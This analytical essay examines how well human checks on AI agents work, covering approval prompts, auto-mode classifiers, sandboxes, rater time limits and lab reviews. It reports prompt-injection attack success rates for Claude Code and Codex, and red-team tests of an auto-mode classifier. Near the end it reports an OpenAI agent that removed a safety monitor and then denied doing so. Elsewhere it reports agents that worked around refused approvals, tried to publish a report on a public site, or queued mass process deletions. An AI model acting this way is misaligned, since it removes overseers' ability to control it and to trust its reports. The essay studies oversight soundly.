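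One group approved every action. In the second, a model let some actions through and asked the participant about the rest. The third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

| | Participants | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
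|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% |
| Model reviews first | 44 | 10.0 | 54% |
| Rules set in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 40% |

The people who wrote rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. They felt about as much in control as the other groups did. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, they did significantly worse than people who approved every action, but not significantly worse than the group with the model. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, but excluding them didn't change the pattern.

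In the group with the model, the 54% understates the model's performance, because it referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. If it had blocked everything it referred, as Claude Code's classifier does, it would have stopped all seven, but also three actions that the task needed. A vendor that adds a screening model therefore still has to decide whether the model should block an action or ask the user about it.

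When every action needed their approval, Yan's participants caught 60% of the unrequested actions, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third were for unrequested actions, whereas the testers had one dangerous command hidden among many routine ones. Yan's cases were also matters of judgement, and people might reasonably want some of the actions, such as phoning the airport, which 88% of these participants allowed. The two studies can't establish a general catch rate for approval prompts, but they suggest that the rate depends heavily on how many prompts people get and how clear they are.

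In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 developers answered questions about permissions. Of these, 42.1% said they sometimes reduced or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. "This really is exhausting", one interviewee said of checking each request.

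More than three-quarters of them also said they looked harder at requests to write files, delete things or gain extra privileges. If they do, a 97% approval rate needn't be alarming, because they might be approving routine requests quickly and focusing on the risky ones. This works only if people notice when a request is risky, and most of Anthropic's testers didn't. The answers are self-reported, so they can't show whether these developers would have done better.

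Salerno and colleagues also warn vendors against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may click "allow" out of habit or haste. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's 97% figure isn't evidence that users want a machine to approve actions for them.

Yan cites a separate stress test by Ji and colleagues, which found that when the user's instructions were deliberately ambiguous, automated permission systems missed some actions that went too far. Anthropic describes the same weakness in its account of the 52 real cases.

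### OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also lets users choose how often it asks. According to Yan, it combines approval modes and fixed rules with a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what a program can reach. Salerno and colleagues note that a user can approve a single action or give broader permission for a session or longer. Codex also has a Full Access mode and an Auto-review mode, which is roughly equivalent to auto mode.

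A sandbox and a classifier stop different mistakes. A sandbox can keep an agent out of a folder however the agent words its command, but it can't check whether the user wanted a file deleted from a folder the agent is allowed to use. A classifier can compare the deletion with the user's request, but it may make the wrong decision. Claude Code also offers a sandbox, which Anthropic says takes more upkeep because users have to configure each new capability. Aleinikov recommends using auto mode, rules and the sandbox together.

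Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in something it reads, such as a web page. The testers ran 72 attacks ten times each:

| Agent and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code, prompts bypassed | 0.09% |
| Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
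| Codex, Full Access | 19.03% |

Nearly every attack on the Claude models failed even with approval prompts bypassed, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Most of the difference between the two products therefore seems to come from the models. Automatic review appeared to help more in Codex, where about 70% fewer attacks succeeded with Auto-review than with Full Access. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after these tests, which could change its result.

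One developer told Salerno and colleagues that they had refused several of Codex's requests in a mode that was supposed to ask for approval. After a while, Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected those refusals. A similar question arises whenever the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action. Anthropic tells the agent to find a safer route and not to work around the block, but someone who sees only the finished work may struggle to tell which it did.

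### Setting boundaries and reviewing results

Developers using approval prompts judge one action at a time, while those using auto mode mostly decide in advance what the agent may touch and then review its output. Developers also set limits and reviewed output before auto mode, but these two steps are now the main points where a person can catch a mistake.

For anyone who keeps the default settings, Anthropic decides most of what the classifier allows and blocks. In March, the defaults blocked more than 20 types of action and treated only the code repository in which the agent was working as trusted. A company can add its own trusted systems and exceptions, as well as actions the classifier must never approve. Whoever writes these rules has to foresee what the agent might try. Yan's participants usually put off that kind of decision by choosing "ask".

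Users still get some prompts and can overrule some blocks. On 30 October, Anthropic changed the screen that lists recently blocked actions so that users can no longer approve an action they can't read in full, for example because the window is too small.

Some customers keep manual approval for the actions they worry about most. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on live systems and checks each of the agent's actions by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same when the agent reviews a colleague's code. A manager at Garner Health has told the classifier not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they may be unusually satisfied, but their exceptions sensibly cover actions that are hard to undo.

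The Nuro engineer once ran an agent from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., which left three pull requests to review. Auto mode can therefore lengthen the code review queue, unless developers put some of the time they save on approval prompts into reviewing code.

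## Which AI safety claims assume that a person is checking

A company that trains AI models often can't be sure that a model is aligned, meaning that it pursues what the company and its users intend. The company may still argue that the model is safe to use with oversight, because people who can see what the model does, correct it and stop it will catch the harmful mistakes. That argument relies on human checkpoints, many of which the company's customers run.

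### Five premises

For a person's check to make up for an unreliable model, five things have to be true:

- Reach: outputs with serious consequences get to a person.
- Judgement: that person can tell a good output from a bad one.
- Time: they have long enough to do it.
- Power: they can stop the action before it does harm.
- Feedback: what they find gets back to the developer.

Reach, judgement, time and power protect anyone the output under review would harm. Feedback lets the developer fix faults it wouldn't otherwise hear about, which protects everyone else who uses the model.

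Suppose a model produces 1,000 seriously harmful outputs in a year across all the companies that use it. The shares below are invented, and each applies only to the outputs left over from the row above:

| | Share | Harmful outputs left |
|---|---|---|
| The output reaches a person | 80% | 800 |
| The person could recognise the harm, given time | 70% | 560 |
| The person has that time | 75% | 420 |
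| The person can still stop the action | 90% | 378 |

Together, these shares mean that people stop only 38% of the harmful outputs, even though no single share looks alarming. If all four were 90%, people would stop 66%. For people to stop 90%, four equal shares would each have to be above 97%.

The developer learns even less. If reviewers report one in five of the 420 harmful outputs they recognise, it receives 84 reports. This counts all 420 because reviewers can report harmful outputs even when they can't stop them.

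Multiplying works here because each share describes only the cases that passed the previous step. It gives the wrong result when a company averages each share separately and the failures are linked. Suppose half of the harmful outputs occur on quiet days, when 95% reach a reviewer, who catches 90% of those. The rest occur on busy days, when only 45% reach a reviewer, who catches 30%. The averages are 70% and 60%, which multiply to 42%. The true figure is higher, at 49.5%, because the reviewer catches a larger share on the days when more harmful outputs reach them. On busy days, however, reviewers stop only 13.5% of harmful outputs.

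A backup check catches less when it tends to miss the same things as the first check. If an automatic monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and a person misses 40%, only 4% would get past both if their misses were independent. But if the person misses every action that the monitor misses, 10% would get past both. Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code showed a mild version of this overlap. The human testers missed 86% of all the dangerous commands, but 95% of those that the automatic classifier had missed.

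### OpenAI's Model Spec

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says it wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight".

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a separate principle on oversight, which no instruction in a conversation can override. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the two versions, a model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop it. It must also accept that its judgement can be wrong, even when it is confident. The previous version already included an instruction not to make avoiding shutdown a goal, but it had no section on cooperating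 with oversight.

This principle mostly concerns power. A model that follows it will stop when told to, but a person first has to notice a reason to stop it. At the online shop, a perfectly obedient refund agent would still pay $2,400 for a $240 lamp if the reviewer approved the payment.

The Spec also tells models to raise concerns through proper channels if they see signs of dangerous or hidden behaviour. That could help with reach and feedback, since the model itself would bring a problem to someone's attention. But it requires a channel and a person with time to read the reports.

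Other parts of the Spec rely on the user's judgement. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes one of its examples, an agent that pays bills automatically but asks before paying one whose bank details have changed. This is a good place for a check because a fraudster might have sent the new details. The check works if the person phones the supplier on a number they already have. If they click "yes" because they recognise the company name, the fraudster gets the money and the record shows that a person approved the payment.

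Under the revised Spec, a model also needs explicit permission before causing large side effects that the user's request didn't imply. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI moved this principle from the highest level to one that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets the move but also reports an assessment from Opus, an Anthropic model, that it changes little in practice because users could already give such permission. The protection depends on users understanding what they are allowing.

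In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's Spec warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model should bring up overlooked consequences and then let the person choose, which means the person decides even after only skimming the warning. OpenAI's reason for leaving these decisions to people would therefore still apply if models improved.

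Deciding when an agent should ask is harder. An agent that asks about everything wears out its user, but if it rarely asks, the user has nothing to check. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The changed bank details are an easy case. A supplier that changes its name after a merger, or doubles its usual invoice in December, would be a better test.

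A customer also cannot assume that the model behaves as the Spec describes. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. If a company's staff check the work only when the agent asks them a question, the company is therefore relying on the agent to ask.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises OpenAI's division of work, in which OpenAI sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, companies that build on the models direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work. This leaves open who makes sure that a user with the right knowledge checks the output.

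### Microsoft, Anthropic and the usage policies

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its in-house models on 14 September 2026 (Gibson, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, 2026). The 37-page document aims to keep people in meaningful control (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). In an interview, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

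Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when the article was published.

Like OpenAI's principle on oversight, these rules protect a person's power to stop the model. They also leave tasks unfinished, and someone has to decide what to do with each one. Suppose an agent stops because a rule keeps it out of a customer database. An employee with time to investigate might find that the agent never needed the database, but one with a quota might grant access just to get the task finished, even if the model has followed the code perfectly.

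Anthropic gives its most direct advice about human checks in its August article on making auto mode the default in Claude Code. It writes that for high-stakes changes to live systems, "we still recommend reviewing Claude's actions yourself". To follow this advice, a user must recognise in advance that a change is high-stakes, leave the default mode and judge each action correctly.

Anthropic's advice sends the most serious cases to manual review, which did worse in the company's own experiment, with a catch rate of 13.6% against the classifier's 89%. The advice could still be right. Someone who turns on manual review before changing a live database expects danger and knows the database, whereas the testers met one dangerous command among routine requests in code that wasn't theirs. Anthropic hasn't published a catch rate for people in that situation, so its advice is a plausible guess.

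Usage policies, the terms on which developers let customers use their models, can require human review. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit, employment and medicine without human review. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2025) required a qualified professional to review certain advice and decisions in fields such as law, healthcare and insurance, but only when the output went to consumers.

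These conditions require reach, and Anthropic's also addresses judgement by asking for a qualified person. Neither sets a minimum time per case or a catch rate. A customer could meet both with a qualified doctor who signs off 50 decisions in ten seconds. The developer would probably find out only if someone complained, because the review usually happens in the customer's own software. Some customers are also legally required to provide review, but those requirements don't set a minimum time per case either.

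### The people who rate AI answers

People also check AI output during training. In a common method, raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then trains the main model to produce answers that the second model predicts raters would prefer. A mistake by the shop's reviewer affects one refund, but the main model learns the mistakes that raters make repeatedly.

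Time limits on raters can change what a model learns. Suppose raters compare a plain, correct answer with a polished one that contains a false claim. Those who check the facts always choose the correct answer, and those who don't choose the polished one 70% of the time. If 40% of raters check, the correct answer wins 58% of comparisons. If a shorter time limit means only 15% check, it wins 40.5%, and training starts to favour the polished answer, even though raters' opinion of false claims hasn't changed.

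*How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (*The Guardian*, 2025) describes the working conditions of contract raters who evaluated Google's AI. One rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, although a task could mean reading, fact-checking and rating about 500 words. Google replied that its suppliers employ the raters. It said the ratings are one of many data points for measuring how well its systems work, and don't directly affect its algorithms or models.

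Participants in a study by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind fact-checked about 25 sentences an hour. A 500-word answer has roughly 25 sentences, so at that pace a rater with 15 minutes could check about a quarter of it. The true coverage could be much higher, because many sentences don't need checking and an experienced rater may know which ones to skip.

The raters' accounts show that some felt rushed, but not how many errors they missed. Google could measure this by giving some raters 15 minutes and others 30 to check the same answers, which would contain known errors. If Google's reply is right, hurried ratings would affect what it believes about its models more than how it trains them. That still matters, because a company that overestimates a model's accuracy has less reason to improve the model.

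### Human checks inside the labs

AI companies also use AI agents to build their next models. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

The 88% figure shows that the lab's work depends on people, but not that people check it. An engineer is involved in a change whether they read every line or only describe the task, correct the agent once and accept the result. The figure is closer to a measure of how much help the agents need. It should fall as they improve, and people will then see fewer changes unless the lab requires someone to look at the ones the agents could have made alone.

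*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI similarly calls people "central to AI development" in its own research, although its agents complete without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The agents did best at checking on training runs, with 79% success. If OpenAI hands that work to agents, people will rely on AI to detect when another AI's training has gone wrong.

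OpenAI also checks whole models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one review before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's own staff, and another before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

These reviews avoid some of the problems at the refund desk. The company makes few such decisions, can spend days on each, and makes them before more people are exposed to the model. Fatigue and long queues are less of a threat than pressure to release the product. Reviewers also depend on the evidence they get, so even a careful reviewer may approve a flawed model if the tests leave out an important kind of failure. An outsider would want to know who can refuse a release, whether anyone has done so, and how often problems appeared later in models that had passed.

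In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's argument that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

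If METR is right, the low risk is little evidence of how well human checks work, because the models couldn't easily have done catastrophic harm even without them. The checks will matter more as capabilities grow. Suppose a model's attempts to cause a catastrophe would succeed 1% of the time without safeguards, and safeguards miss 60% of attempts. Then 0.6% of attempts succeed. If a more capable model's attempts would succeed 20% of the time, safeguards could miss only 3% of them to keep the rate at 0.6%. The safeguards would have to improve that much against a more capable model.

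METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report. Because of these examples, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Customers who read only the public version might therefore have trusted the monitoring more than METR did.

### The case for relying on weak checks

A defender of the labs could accept most of this and still think the worry is overstated, because no serious developer relies only on a person reading each output. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, which limits the damage a model can do even if nobody is watching. It also has a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists Control Room, a tool announced on 9 November 2026 for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

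Automatic monitors have also stopped real mistakes. Anthropic describes a long session in which one of its agents tried to end processes across about 2,000 groups of running software. The agent had also queued deletions that would have removed hundreds of the processors its training jobs were using. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran. In another case, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website, but the classifier blocked it.

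With monitors like these in place, even a weak human check may be useful. It leaves a record that investigators can use later. It makes someone responsible, and employees who know that a colleague may read their approvals have a reason to take care. Reviewers also sometimes catch important problems, as when a person stopped an AI agent's unsanctioned change in an incident involving the UK AI Security Institute.

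Weak checks are also better at finding recurring faults than one-off faults. A reviewer who catches only 14% of errors will probably miss any particular one. But if the same fault appears in 20 outputs and each review is independent, the chance that at least one review catches it is about 95%. A developer with thousands of customers could therefore learn of a common fault even if every reviewer missed most errors.

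This is a good argument for keeping weak checks, but a weaker argument for relying on them than it seems. Detecting a recurring fault helps the developer only if reviewers report it, and it comes too late to prevent a single catastrophic action. Twenty reviewers won't catch a forged receipt that convinces all of them. A record and a responsible employee are useful after the harm, though the employee may take the blame for a check that was never likely to work.

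The automatic monitor also needs someone to check it. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test its classifier with artificial attacks. Apollo reported which attacks got through, and Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

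Anthropic and Apollo could repeat their tests until the classifier improved, which would be difficult with thousands of separate human reviewers. But people had to design the attacks, decide what counted as a miss and notice that the improved version had some new weaknesses. Anthropic also warns that the 7% miss rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because Apollo built the attacks to find weak points. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, someone has to examine a sample of the actions the classifier allowed.

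A company can add a second automatic monitor to watch the first, but both may miss the same problems, and someone still has to find out whether they do. A monitor can also stop running. Constantin reports that in October 2026, OpenAI said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and that the agent then denied removing it. A person or system outside the agent's control has to be able to notice when a monitor stops running.

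Automatic review therefore changes who has to satisfy the five premises. Thousands of users no longer have to judge every command, but the few people who test the classifier need to see its misses, understand them and have the authority to delay an update. This is probably a better use of human attention, since testers can have more time and more relevant skill. But a fault they miss in a default classifier affects every customer who uses it, while a tired reviewer's mistake at the shop affects only the shop's refunds.

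### What developers know about their customers' checks

A developer that relies on its customers' reviewers needs facts about them. It can collect some of these through its own product:

| | What the developer could see | What only the customer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | How often its product asks for approval | Which outputs staff review in other software |
| Judgement | Approvals and rejections | What share of errors reviewers catch |
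| Time | Seconds between a prompt and an answer | How many other cases the reviewer has that day |
| Power | Whether the product lets users stop an action | Whether managers discourage staff from doing so |
| Feedback | The problems that customers report | The problems that staff find but never report |

Anthropic publishes an unusual amount of the information in the middle column, including that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, how many users have written broad permissions in advance, and how many sessions start with prompts turned off. These figures are good evidence of how often a person is asked to check, but not of how well they judge, which Anthropic needed its experiment to measure.

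A developer usually sees less of the review when a customer builds its own product on the model. If the shop's refund agent runs on OpenAI's model, OpenAI may process the text of a proposed refund, but the review happens in the shop's own software. OpenAI wouldn't know how long the reviewer spent on it, whether they opened the customer's photographs, or whether a script was approving every refund.

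Customers often don't know how many errors their checks catch. Surveys such as the UK government's cover whether businesses check AI output, but not how many errors they catch, and the main laws on human review don't require anyone to measure this. No developer appears to publish catch rates from its customers' checkpoints. A safety argument that relies on those checkpoints therefore depends on an unmeasured catch rate.

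Developers could start to measure how often reviewers catch errors by giving customers a tool that plants known errors in the review queue and reports the results without naming any reviewer. If 200 customers each planted 50 errors, the 10,000 results would let the developer estimate the average catch rate to within about one percentage point.

The developer would also need to know how much catch rates vary between customers. If reviewers at 150 of the customers caught 70% of the errors and reviewers at the other 50 caught 10%, the average would be 55%, which describes neither group. Fifty planted errors per customer are enough to tell the two groups apart, so the developer could keep stricter automatic limits for customers whose reviewers miss most errors.

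Customers might refuse the test, since a low score could embarrass them or help someone sue them. Those that volunteered would probably have better checks than the rest. A developer could make the test a condition of using its model for high-stakes decisions, as the usage policies already require human review, but it might lose customers to a competitor that asked for less. It would also have to decide what to do about a customer that failed, and couldn't later claim it hadn't known about the failure.
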